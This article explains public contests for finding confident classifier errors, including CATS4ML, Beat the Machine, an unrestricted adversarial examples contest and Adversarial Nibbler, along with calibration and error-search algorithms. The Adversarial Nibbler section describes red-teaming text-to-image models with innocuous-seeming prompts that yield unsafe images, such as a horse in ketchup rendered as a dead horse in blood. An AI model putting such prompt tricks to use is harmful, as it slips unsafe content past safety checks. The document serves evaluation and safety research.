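# Public challenges to find images that classifiers get wrong, and what their test sets show

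## Why ordinary test sets miss confident errors

An image classifier is a program that names the things in a photograph and gives each name a score. Developers usually judge it by the share of photographs it labels correctly in a test set, a collection whose correct labels people have already settled. That figure hardly reflects errors on kinds of photograph that the test set barely contains. When the wrong labels also have high scores, nothing in the output suggests a mistake. The public challenges described here are open contests to find such photographs. Google researchers ran one called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), which closed in April 2021. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) announced it in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, where they objected that many evaluation datasets consist of items that are easy to judge, such as photos with an obvious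 subject, and leave out the ambiguity of real scenes.

### How a classifier arrives at a score

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes as working in two stages. Most of the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features; ViT-B/16, a common image network, produces 768 of them. A final layer then computes one raw score per label, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus an offset: z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the feature list for image x and training has fixed the weights W and the offsets b. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. For example, if the logits are 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for muffin, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the softmax scores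 are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The program answers "cat", and its confidence is the highest score, 0.936.

With softmax, a higher probability for one label means lower probabilities for the others, which suits a photograph of one thing. But a photograph of a breakfast table may show a muffin, a child and a smile, so for such images developers use models that give each of many labels its own probability. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) calls these large label space models. A score of 0.98 for "muffin" is a confident yes, 0.02 is a confident no, and 0.5 is undecided. The model is marked right or wrong on each image-label pair (one image and one label that may or may not apply to it) rather than on each image. The organisers' slides for the challenge, *CATS4ML* (2021), show how one mistake can count twice. If a model labels a bagel as a doughnut, "doughnut"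 is a false positive (the model assigns a label that does not apply) and "bagel" is a false negative (it withholds a label that does).

Confidence matters because deployed systems act on it. Shin and Kim describe the usual arrangement, in which the system accepts answers whose confidence clears a threshold and abstains on the rest, which can then go to a person. This works only to the extent that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, because the system accepts any wrong answer that clears the threshold.

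A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores can be read as probabilities. By the standard definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They tested this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network was well calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, later found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions (the sliding filters of earlier designs). Very high scores are still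 common, though. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from copying, reports a median top score above 0.99999 for a network on CIFAR-10, a similar benchmark with ten classes. If people reviewed only answers with scores below 0.99, they would miss at least half of that network's answers.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can make systematic errors at high confidence, because calibration is a property of averages. If 9,900 of 10,000 predictions at confidence 0.99 are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that level, whether the 100 errors are scattered over every kind of photograph or are all the photographs of one particular kind. This is why *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes calibrating every classifier before searching for errors, so that any confident error found would count as a systematic mistake and not as an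 artefact of inflated scores.

### What a benchmark score averages away

A test set estimates a classifier's average accuracy from a sample, as an opinion poll estimates support. Suppose a developer randomly samples 10,000 of the photographs the classifier will be used on, and it labels 9,500 correctly. This gives a precise estimate of average accuracy, 95% with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

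Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 is of a kind that the classifier always gets wrong. A test set of 10,000 photographs will contain one of them on average, and has about a 37% chance of containing none. Always failing on that kind lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. This is the favourable case, in which the test set is a random sample of the photographs the classifier will be used on. If the people who assembled it preferred clear pictures with one obvious subject, as Aroyo and Paritosh suspect of many benchmarks, some kinds may be missing altogether, and a larger test set chosen the same way will not include them.

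### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) opens with Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and both terms are still used. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines them by the model's confidence. A known unknown is an input that a model gets wrong with low confidence, so the low score is a warning, while an unknown unknown is one that it gets wrong with high confidence.

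Their example is hypothetical. The training photographs show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Nose shape, whiskers and eyes would all help to tell the animals apart, but colour alone separates them perfectly, so a model may come to rely only on colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. A test set drawn from the same collection would not reveal the fault, since it has no white dogs either, and the model could score 100% on it. The model would make the same error on every white dog, and Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search algorithm on the assumption that confident errors cluster in this way.

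Active learning, the standard method for choosing which images people should label, misses confident errors. The developer runs the model over unlabelled images, asks people to label those on which it is least certain, and trains it again. In Aroyo and Paritosh's example, a person is asked whether a photo shows a cat only if the model is unsure. The colour-bound model might score a grey dog 0.55 for "cat" and a white dog 0.97, which would put the grey dog at the top of the labelling queue and the white dog near the bottom. Training on labels for the grey dogs might lead the model to rely on noses instead, which would also correct its errors on white dogs, but nobody would learn that those errors had existed. Attenberg and colleagues grant that uncertain cases are useful for tuning a model, but write that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look" when the goal is to find unknown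 unknowns.

Measurements on plankton images suggest that errors close to the white dog example are realistic. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) reports how classifiers handled organisms of kinds that were not among their labels. On three datasets, the classifiers gave 28.0%, 50.4% and 38.5% of these images a confidence above 0.90. They put most images of each unfamiliar kind into one or a few familiar classes. The parallel is imperfect because "dog" was an available answer for the white dog, whereas these classifiers had no correct label to choose. But someone who reviewed only low-confidence cases would not notice how often the classifiers gave unfamiliar images high scores.

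Improving a network does not by itself prevent confident errors. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) concerns images that resemble the known classes but fall just outside them. In one of its comparisons, accuracy on the known classes rose from 0.101 to 0.495, while the rate of confident false acceptances rose from 0.484 to 0.869. Shin and Kim offer a partial explanation. Confidence is a single number computed from hundreds of features, so around any given image, small changes affect it along only one direction in feature space. For ViT-B/16, small changes in the other 767 directions do not change it, to a first approximation. An image can therefore be unusual in many ways that its confidence score does not reflect.

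### The price of random inspection

If the scores give no warning, the obvious fallback is to have people check a random sample of the model's output. Attenberg and colleagues worked out what this costs. Their case was a classifier of web pages, for a firm that wants to keep advertisements away from hate speech, but the sum is the same for photographs. Take hateful pages to be 0.1% of all pages, and let the classifier be right 95% of the time on hateful pages and on harmless ones alike. A random page is then both hateful and missed with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, which is one page in 20,000. An average sample of that size looks like this:

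| | Classifier passes the page | Classifier flags the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Harmless | 18,981 | 999 | 19,980 |

So the inspectors read about 20,000 pages, on average, to find one missed page, and turn up about 1,000 false alarms on the way. (Attenberg and colleagues printed "95% error rate", but the calculation requires 95% accuracy. With a true error rate of 95%, a missed page would turn up about once in 1,050 inspections.) Skipping the flagged pages would still leave 18,982 to read. Reading 20,000 pages gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one missed page, and raising that chance to 95% would take some 60,000 pages. Attenberg and colleagues add that a reliable label often needs more than one reader per page.

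All this work yields a single miss, and the classifier may have had low confidence in that answer. Confident misses are rarer, and confident misses of one particular kind are rarer still. Overall accuracy doesn't help find them either, since a program that automatically passed every page would be 99.9% accurate.

Some businesses learn of their mistakes without having to search for them. A bank, for example, hears about a missed fraud from the customer. But nobody tells the advertising firm that a page it approved was hateful, and most wrong labels on photographs also go unreported. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid people to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong, and CATS4ML applied the idea to photographs.

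### Open Images and its answer key

The photographs came from Open Images, a public dataset that Google assembled from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that CATS4ML used, which has 9,178,275 images and 19,794 classes with labels that people have checked, from "animal" to "Pembroke welsh corgi" to "love". The collectors took images with a suitable licence and did not search by keyword. They also removed pictures that appear elsewhere on the internet, which left fewer of the simple images common in search results. For a benchmark, the dataset therefore contains a good deal of clutter, which makes it a sensible place to look for images that classifiers get wrong.

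Open Images has nine million images and 20,000 possible labels, too many combinations to check by hand, so machines did most of the labelling. *Overview of Open Images V4* reports that the training images have 79.0 million machine-generated labels, with a "substantial false positive rate", and 27.9 million labels that people verified. *Overview of Open Images V7* lists 164.8 million machine-generated and 58.8 million verified labels, about the same ratio.

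For the validation and test images, Kuznetsova and colleagues ran a classifier, kept every label that scored above 0.5, and asked people whether each one applied. This catches false positives well. People answered no to 562,347 of the 1,667,399 labels they checked on the test images, about a third. But it does little to catch false negatives. If a photograph contains a muffin and the classifier gave "muffin" a score of 0.02, nobody was asked about a muffin, and the label stays unverified. A test image has on average about 13 verified labels, counting both yes and no answers, and the other 19,780 or so are unknown. The verified labels therefore leave out the objects that the classifier was most confidently wrong to rule out. For the training images, the team sampled labels across the whole range of scores, so people did check some low-scoring ones, but they verified only about five labels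 per image.

Parrish and colleagues write that the challenge rested on three assumptions: the machine labeller probably makes mistakes, the mistakes are systematic, and studying them can improve later labellers. Participants searched the machine-labelled images for labels they thought were wrong.

### Found photographs and computed noise

"Adversarial" has two meanings in this field. The older one refers to images altered by calculation. An attacker with access to a network can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker raises the score of a wrong label, then adjust all the pixels accordingly. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network's answer changes. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI* (2019) recounts that in 2018 a group from Google Brain and Princeton objected that research on such alterations had become too theoretical, arguing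 that a real attacker would more likely use a different photograph. The criticism prompted Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, to compile what he called natural adversarial examples, which are unmanipulated images selected because a model misclassifies them.

CATS4ML accepted only natural examples, meaning unaltered photographs. Aroyo and Paritosh reasoned that doctored images expose what a deliberate manipulator could exploit, and that real photographs are the better guide to failures in everyday use. The drawback is that someone must decide what a found photograph shows before anyone can say that the model got it wrong. A doctored picture of a cat still shows a cat, so it can keep the original's label.

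### Black swans

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) calls the product of the challenge a "black-swan benchmark test set", which in practice means a set of rare or surprising errors found by deliberate search. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they saw black ones in Australia. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) used the bird as a name for events that lie outside regular expectations, that have an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as though they had been predictable.

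A bagel with the wrong label meets the second condition only in unusual circumstances, and a photograph that someone found by searching for it need not be rare. The CATS4ML usage is closer to the logical point about swans, that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Taleb warns against confusing that point with his own in a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the opening part of the same prologue. In another footnote, which fits the challenge better, he writes that a Black Swan is relative to the observer, and that an attack surprises its victims but not the people who planned it. Similarly, a confident misclassification surprises the developer who trusted the score, but it may be obvious to anyone who looks at the picture.

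## Setting the rules and rewards of a challenge

In a challenge to find errors, the organiser supplies the models and the participants submit the data, the reverse of most machine-learning competitions. Codabench, a platform for running competitions, offers this arrangement under the name "inverted benchmarks". Participants look for errors where points are easiest to earn, so the rules strongly influence which errors they find.

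### The organiser's choices

The organiser first decides where the images may come from. In an open pool, participants may submit any picture they can find or take, including kinds of photograph that the organiser never thought of. But every picture then needs checking, because it has no label and may be doctored. A closed pool is a fixed collection that everyone can download. The organiser can compute the models' scores for it in advance and spot duplicates by file name, and other researchers can later rerun the test on the same files. However, participants cannot find errors on kinds of photograph that the collection lacks.

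The list of labels has to be short enough for people to search. Parrish and colleagues judged that participants were unlikely to get through all the labels in Open Images. A short list also makes it practical to define each label carefully.

If a challenge targets only one model, many of the errors participants find may be peculiar to that model. Errors that several models share are more likely to recur in the next model, but counting only shared errors excludes those that a single model makes. The organiser also decides whether participants can see the model itself, so that they can compute where it fails, or only its answer to each submission, or nothing until the results come out.

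People have to decide what an image shows before they can call a model's answer wrong. Organisers differ on how many judges to use and how many must agree. They also differ on whether any wrong answer counts or only a confident one. That choice matters a lot if the aim is to find unknown unknowns, which are errors a model makes with high confidence.

The last thing to set is the reward, which can be money, points or publicity. If every error earns the same reward, participants will do best by looking for the easiest errors. Attenberg and colleagues learned this when they built Beat the Machine, and they describe both the designs that failed and the one they kept.

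### Beat the Machine, a design repaired three times

In Beat the Machine, players looked for web pages, rather than images, that a classifier got wrong. There were two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and players could submit any page on the web. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that each page had a correct answer that nobody would dispute. They hired the players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and found trusted judges elsewhere to make the system harder to game.

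In the first design, players submitted the addresses of pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier did get wrong. Judges took from a few minutes to a few hours to check a page, which was a problem because players could not tell in the meantime whether they were playing well.

In the second design, the classifier ran as soon as a player entered an address, and the player saw its answer and judged whether it was correct. A player who disagreed could submit the page and immediately receive provisional points, which turned into money once a judge confirmed the error. Attenberg and colleagues wanted hateful pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, but players mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful.

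The earlier calculation for 20,000 random pages shows why. The classifier flags 1,018 pages, of which 999 are false alarms, so a player who looks for flagged pages and disputes every one will be right 98% of the time. Among the 18,982 pages that the classifier passes, there is only one miss. If both errors earn the same bonus, players have no good reason to look for it. Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and always insisting that the classifier was wrong.

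For the third design, Attenberg and colleagues split the game into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. Players found this easier to understand, and the system could now reject useless submissions without a judge. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, the system could reject a page that the classifier clearly flagged as hateful, whatever the player said about it. Before the split, players had a reason to dispute the classifier's decision on such pages, hoping a judge would side with them.

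The final design changed the bonus so that it grew with the classifier's misplaced confidence. The maximum was 1,000 points, worth 50 cents, for an error at close to 100% confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call the bonus proportional to the size of the error but print no formula. The simplest one that fits the description is

bonus = 50 cents × |truth − score|,

where the score is the classifier's probability that the page is hateful, and the truth is 1 for a hateful page and 0 for a harmless one. Take a hateful page that the classifier passes with 100% confidence. Its score is 0, so the bonus is 50 × 1 = 50 cents. If the classifier passes the page with only 75% confidence, the score is 0.25 and the bonus is 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 cents, or 750 points.

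Players also got a small bonus when the classifier was right but unsure, for example when it gave a hateful page a 60% chance of being hateful. Under the formula above, that bonus would be 20 cents, which is not very small, so the real scale may have been steeper. If the scale started from zero at 50% confidence, the error at 75% would earn 25 cents.

If the bonus is proportional to the classifier's confidence, an error made with full confidence earns only a third more than one made at 75%. A player who needs twice as long to find the fully confident error would earn more per hour by collecting errors at 75%. A proportional bonus therefore favours unknown unknowns only if they are not much harder to find. An organiser who expects them to be much harder should pay a larger premium.

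### What the players found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with stratified random sampling, a standard way to check a classifier's output. They divided the range of scores from 0 to 1 into equal bins and had people inspect the same number of random pages from each. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more pages on which the classifier is unsure. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the inspected pages and more than 25% of the pages that players submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

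The two percentages measure slightly different things, because a player could try many pages, look at the classifier's answers and submit only the promising ones, whereas every page that an inspector opened counted. The comparison therefore shows that the game saves judges' time, but it is less informative about total human effort. The game was still cheap. With a 27% success rate, the base pay and bonus for one hate-speech error come to at most about 51 cents, not counting the judges' wages and the small bonuses for unsure answers.

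A higher success rate would not mean much by itself. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, inspectors could raise theirs just by sampling more low-confidence pages, and all the extra errors would be known unknowns. The severity of the errors is better evidence. A quarter of the errors that players found, or six or seven per 100 submissions, were severe, meaning the classifier had passed the page as harmless with 100% confidence. In the stratified sample, most errors were near misses, where the classifier could almost as easily have given the other answer.

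Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the severe errors had anything in common, since a developer could learn little about what to fix from unrelated errors. They trained a new model on only the pages that players had found, to separate the offensive pages that the classifier had missed from the harmless ones that it had flagged. They measured its accuracy by cross-validation, which means training on some of the pages, testing on the rest and then rotating the parts. If the errors had nothing in common, training on some of them would not help with the others. The new model did well, and better than a model trained and tested the same way on pages from the stratified sample. Each model did poorly on the other's pages, which suggests that the players had found different kinds of errors from those in the sample.

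Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the game uncovers systematic errors. They are probably right, but the test cannot fully establish this. Players who used similar search terms, or kept returning to the same few sites, would submit similar pages for that reason alone, and a model could learn the similarity. High accuracy shows that the finds have a pattern, but that pattern could reflect how the players searched as well as how the classifier fails.

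### How CATS4ML worked

CATS4ML limited participants to 1.3 million photographs, which the organisers selected from Open Images, and a fixed list of target labels. By Parrish and colleagues' count, the list had eight objects (such as "canoe" and "lipstick"), nine roles and professions (such as "nurse" and "bus driver"), three events (such as "funeral" and "Thanksgiving") and three abstract concepts ("child", "smile" and "selfie"). The organisers wanted uncontroversial subjects, but they deliberately included some labels that are open to interpretation, such as "athlete", which can mean different things in different cultures.

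Accounts of the challenge differ on a few details. Aroyo and Paritosh announced 24 labels, while Parrish and colleagues list 23. Parrish and colleagues say the challenge ran for four months, but the dataset's own description, reproduced in Gitstar Ranking's *cats4ml dataset*, gives three months, from January to April 2021. Parrish and colleagues also say the images came from version 4 of Open Images, whereas the announcement and the organisers' slides give no version number.

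A participant opened an account, downloaded the list of images and labels, and browsed the photographs in the dataset's web viewer. In the example in the slides, *CATS4ML*, a search for the label "muffin" brings up images that carry it, and the organisers picked out four that might not contain a muffin. The participant would enter these images in a file with the label "muffin", upload the file, subject to a quota, and wait for the leaderboard to update. Participants could keep submitting until the closing date. They could see the labels in the viewer but learned only later whether a submission had scored, much as in the first version of Beat the Machine.

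Participants who browse by label naturally find false positives. Someone who searches for "muffin" sees photographs that already have the label, and only has to notice the ones where it is wrong. To find a muffin that the models missed, the participant has to look elsewhere, perhaps under "cupcake" or "breakfast". CATS4ML had no separate tasks for the two kinds of error, and the results for individual labels are lopsided. Among the image-label pairs on which at least 66% of raters later agreed, 428 of the images submitted for "muffin" did not show one and 19 did, while 1,305 of the images submitted for "bird" showed a bird and 43 did not. The muffin images are therefore useful for studying false positives but almost useless for studying missed muffins, and the bird images are useful mainly for studying missed birds.

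### Points for contradicting an average

Participants earned points by submitting image-label pairs on which the raters' votes contradicted the average score of several models. In the slides' example, an image earns a point if the raters say it shows no muffin but the models' answer is "muffin".

Aroyo and Paritosh wanted images on which many models would "confidently disagree" with people, but the rule they announced depends only on whether the raters disagree with the models' average score, which is not the same as rewarding confidence. Suppose four models score a photograph for "muffin", the raters say it contains no muffin, and an average above 0.5 counts as a yes (a cut-off assumed for this example). The last column applies the simple Beat the Machine formula to the first model alone.

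| Scores of the four models | Average | CATS4ML | Beat the Machine bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | Scores | 47.5 cents |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | Scores | 27.5 cents |
| 0.99, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | Does not score | 49.5 cents |

All four models are confidently wrong about the first photograph, so it is the kind of unknown unknown the organisers wanted. The second earns as much as the first, although every model is unsure about it, making it a known unknown. The third is an unknown unknown for one model but earns nothing, because the other three lower the average.

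There is a case for averaging the models' scores, because the organisers were building a test set for other people's models, and an image that fools several models is more useful for that than one that fools a single model. But they could have kept the averaging and also rewarded confident errors, for example by making the points proportional to the gap between the average score and the raters' answer. Because they didn't, anyone who wants the unknown unknowns has to pick them out of the collection afterwards, using each model's scores.

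### Ten participants and a great many birds

Parrish and colleagues report that ten people submitted entries. Between them they sent in more than 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 13,683 were valid, meaning that the image came from Open Images and the label from the list. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 10,668 unique pairs. (On more than a third of these, the raters could not reach clear agreement.)

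The closed pool made the validity check simple and lets anyone obtain the same photographs to test another model. It also limited the errors participants could find to those in photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under a suitable licence. The pool's 1.3 million images and 23 labels make about 30 million possible pairs, and participants submitted only roughly one in 2,800 of them. If a kind of error is missing from the submissions, the models may still make it.

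Participants could submit as many images as they liked for whichever labels they preferred, and 2,781 image-label pairs, or 26%, are for "bird". "Bird", "smile", "lipstick" and "canoe" together make up more than half the collection. The six least popular labels, which include "physician", "teacher" and "nurse", have 416 pairs in total, about 4%. Parrish and colleagues suggest several reasons for the number of birds: Open Images has many of them, they are easy to browse, and people know the many ways in which a picture can show one. None of these reasons concerns how badly the models perform, so the fact that "bird" has about 60 times as many pairs as "nurse" is not evidence that the models have 60 times as much trouble with birds.

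Having only ten participants adds to the problem. Each submitted nearly 1,400 valid pairs on average, so one person's favourite subject or way of searching could account for much of what the collection has under a label. The duplicates, 22% of the valid pairs, may result from this, although they could also come from people uploading the same image twice. Some search algorithms give credit for reaching new kinds of image, but the CATS4ML rule gave the same credit for a pair however many its label already had. The organisers could have capped the number of pairs per label, or lowered the points for labels that already had plenty.

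### A contest that one image could settle

In 2018, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest with an open pool and much stricter judging. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set out the rules. Defenders would submit classifiers with two labels, "bird" and "bicycle", and attackers would try to make them fail with any picture of a bird or a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, give photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators as examples. Defenders had to publish their code and trained models, so attackers could compute where a classifier would fail as well as search for pictures by hand.

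A classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and defenders were not penalised for abstaining on an attacker's picture. An attack succeeded only if the classifier was confident enough to give the wrong label instead of abstaining. To stop defenders from entering a classifier that always abstains, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. The abstention rule fits the definition of an unknown unknown better than the CATS4ML rule does, because an attacker does not win when an unsure classifier abstains.

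At least three people would judge each picture, and one doubtful judge was enough to reject it. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, whole, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half the image. A defender who found an accepted picture ambiguous could appeal to a review board, which could call in more judges or decide for itself. These rules make it hard to argue that the judges were wrong and the classifier right. But they also allow only simple pictures, and Aroyo and Paritosh complained that ordinary benchmarks have too many pictures with an obvious subject.

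Half of the prize money would go to the defenders whose classifier was the first to survive 90 days after the organisers "staked" it, which meant offering a small prize to whoever broke it. The other half would fund the attackers' prizes. A team could also stake its own classifier by putting up the prize itself, and would get the money back if nobody won it. Each team could submit up to ten pictures a day. The organisers planned to publish all attacks weekly, and teams that broke the same classifier in the same week would share the prize.

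One image was enough to break a classifier, and attackers earned nothing for finding further errors in the same classifier. This rule is sensible for testing the claim that a classifier never makes a confident mistake, but poor for learning what kinds of mistake it makes, since attackers had no reason to keep looking after the first. A variety of mistakes might still have built up over time, because each new classifier had to withstand all the earlier attacks before it could enter.

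As far as the public record shows, the prize contest never opened. The organisers began with a warm-up that gave defenders a fixed set of computed attacks: 1,100 pictures with small pixel changes and 1,000 that the organisers had rotated or shifted. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on every attack. In April 2020, according to a status note in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. But the last change to the code dates from September 2020, and a December 2025 listing, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows nothing later.

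The perfect score does not show how the real contest would have gone. Brown and colleagues had shown that a trivial trick, adding random noise to the picture and rounding the classifier's outputs to 0 or 1, stops both kinds of pixel attack without solving the underlying problem. The staking and the 90-day rule are interesting but untested on real players.

### Adversarial Nibbler and the reward for variety

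*Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed a challenge that applied the format to programs that generate images from a written prompt. The organisers included Lora Aroyo, who had led CATS4ML. Players had to write a prompt that seemed safe but produced an unsafe image. One example in the paper is a prompt for a horse sleeping in ketchup, which produces a picture of a dead horse in blood. Players create the material themselves, so they are not limited to a fixed pool.

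The results paper, also called *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), describes the first round. For each prompt, a player saw up to 12 images from five models, in random order and without the models' names. If an image was harmful, the player selected it, answered four questions about the prompt and the harm, and submitted the image with the prompt. Players could immediately see what a prompt produced and adjust it, as in the later versions of Beat the Machine, but they had to wait for the official score.

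Five raters trained in safety work checked each submission. The player earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers rejected majority voting because people have different ideas of what is unsafe. Under a majority rule, a submission with two raters in favour would earn nothing and one with three would earn full marks, instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The models' confidence did not affect the score.

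A player's total was the sum over all submissions, which rewarded players for submitting many versions of a prompt that worked. Parrish, Kirk and colleagues planned to counter this with a creativity badge for the top tenth of players, scored on the number of different tricks, harms and targeted groups in a player's submissions and on how much the prompts differed in meaning. Quaye and colleagues describe the creativity score as a multiplier on the player's points. If two players each had 20 points and hypothetical multipliers of 1 and 1.5, they would finish with 20 and 30. Another minor variation on the same prompt adds at most one point to the sum and has little effect on the multiplier. CATS4ML had no correction like this, though one might have given players a reason to look for the nurses and teachers.

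Even if each person submits varied entries, the whole collection may lack variety when one person supplies much of it. In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something, for a total of 1,518 pairs. Half of those 88 submitted three pairs or fewer, while one person contributed about 37% of the collection. Quaye and colleagues analysed random samples of 147 of this person's pairs so that one style of prompt would not dominate the results. An organiser could also have capped each player's submissions, but this might have discouraged the most productive players.

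The rewards in the Adversarial Nibbler challenge affected who took part. There was no cash, only a public leaderboard and the chance to publish at a workshop, so the organisers aimed their publicity at academics, who were likely to want these rewards. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that more than 70% of first-round participants were in North America and Europe. For the second round, from October 2023 to January 2024, the organisers concentrated on sub-Saharan Africa. They spoke at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, held an event in Lagos, set themed challenges and added incentives for reaching milestones. Of the 111 participants in that round, 83 came from the region, and the round produced about 3,000 examples, including prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Hausa. The organisers introduced all these measures together, so it is hard to tell how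 much the incentives contributed, but recruiting people in the region evidently made a large difference.

A challenge with a broader group of players needs raters suited to judging their submissions. The first round had 14 raters, and Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that this group was probably much less diverse than the players. Players marked 407 submissions as showing stereotypes or bias. Five raters judged each submission, but at least three of them chose that category for only three submissions in the whole collection. In the second round, some players considered a picture of a cat's eye unsafe because of local associations between cats and witchcraft. Under the first round's scoring, the player would have lost 0.2 points for each rater who marked the picture safe because they did not know of the association.

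## Searching a large image collection for errors

CATS4ML participants decided for themselves where to look among the 1.3 million photographs. An algorithm can make that choice instead, based on what people have found so far. Lakkaraju and colleagues believed theirs was the first algorithm for finding unknown unknowns. It needs the model's labels and confidence scores but no access to the model's training data or inner workings. The CATS4ML organisers could have run it, since they held the scores.

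### Grouping confident answers

The search covers one label at a time. The user picks a label whose false positives would be harmful, sets a confidence threshold, and keeps only the images that the model gave that label with confidence above the threshold. In the image experiment of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the label was "cat" and the threshold was 0.65.

The algorithm then sorts these images into groups. In the experiment, it represented each image as a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels (small patches of similar pixels) it contained. A pattern-mining program generates many candidate groups, each defined by a short rule such as "contains patch A but not patch B". A group gets a lower penalty score if its images have similar features and similar confidence scores, and if it differs from other groups in both. Shorter rules also lower the penalty, because they are easier for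 a person to read. Finding the best set of groups that covers every image would take too long, so the algorithm adds one group at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most remaining images relative to its penalty.

The reasoning behind the groups is that if a model gives two similar images the same label with similar confidence, it has probably processed them in the same way. If one label is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too.

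After the grouping, a person checks images one by one. Each check has a utility:

u = 1[true label ≠ c] − γ × cost

The first term is 1 if the image does not belong to the chosen label c, so the model made a confident error, and 0 otherwise. The cost of a check lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight. In the image experiment, every check had a cost of 1 and γ was 0.2, so the utility was 0.8 for finding an error and −0.2 for checking a correct label. The aim is to maximize total utility over a fixed number of checks.

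### Choosing the next group

The algorithm still has to decide which group to draw the next image from. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but every pull on a poor machine is wasted.

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat each group as a slot machine. The algorithm first draws one random image from every group. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest score, which in simplified form is

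score = average utility so far + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of images checked in the group and n is the number checked in all groups. The square root is large for groups with few checks, so the algorithm sooner or later returns to a group that made a bad start.

In the researchers' illustration, one group was mostly white chihuahuas, another mostly white cats and a third mostly brown dogs. They had biased the training photographs as in their white dog example, so the model tended to label white and brown dogs as cats. The run below uses these three groups with invented answers. The last three columns give each group's score after the check.

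| Check | Group | True label | Utility | White chihuahuas | White cats | Brown dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White chihuahuas | dog | 0.8 | | | |
| 2 | White cats | cat | −0.2 | | | |
| 3 | Brown dogs | cat | −0.2 | 2.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 4 | White chihuahuas | dog | 0.8 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 5 | White chihuahuas | dog | 0.8 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 6 | White chihuahuas | dog | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
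| 7 | White chihuahuas | dog | 0.8 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 8 | Brown dogs | dog | 0.8 | 1.71 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| 9 | White cats | cat | −0.2 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 1.78 |

At check 3, the brown dogs look unpromising because the random draw was a cat. The algorithm stays with the chihuahuas for four checks and finds an error each time. It then leaves them anyway, because it has checked each of the other groups only once. The white cats and brown dogs are tied, so it picks one at random, and the brown dog is an error. After another correct white cat, the brown dogs have the highest score, so the tenth image comes from that group. The first nine checks have found six errors, with a total utility of 4.2.

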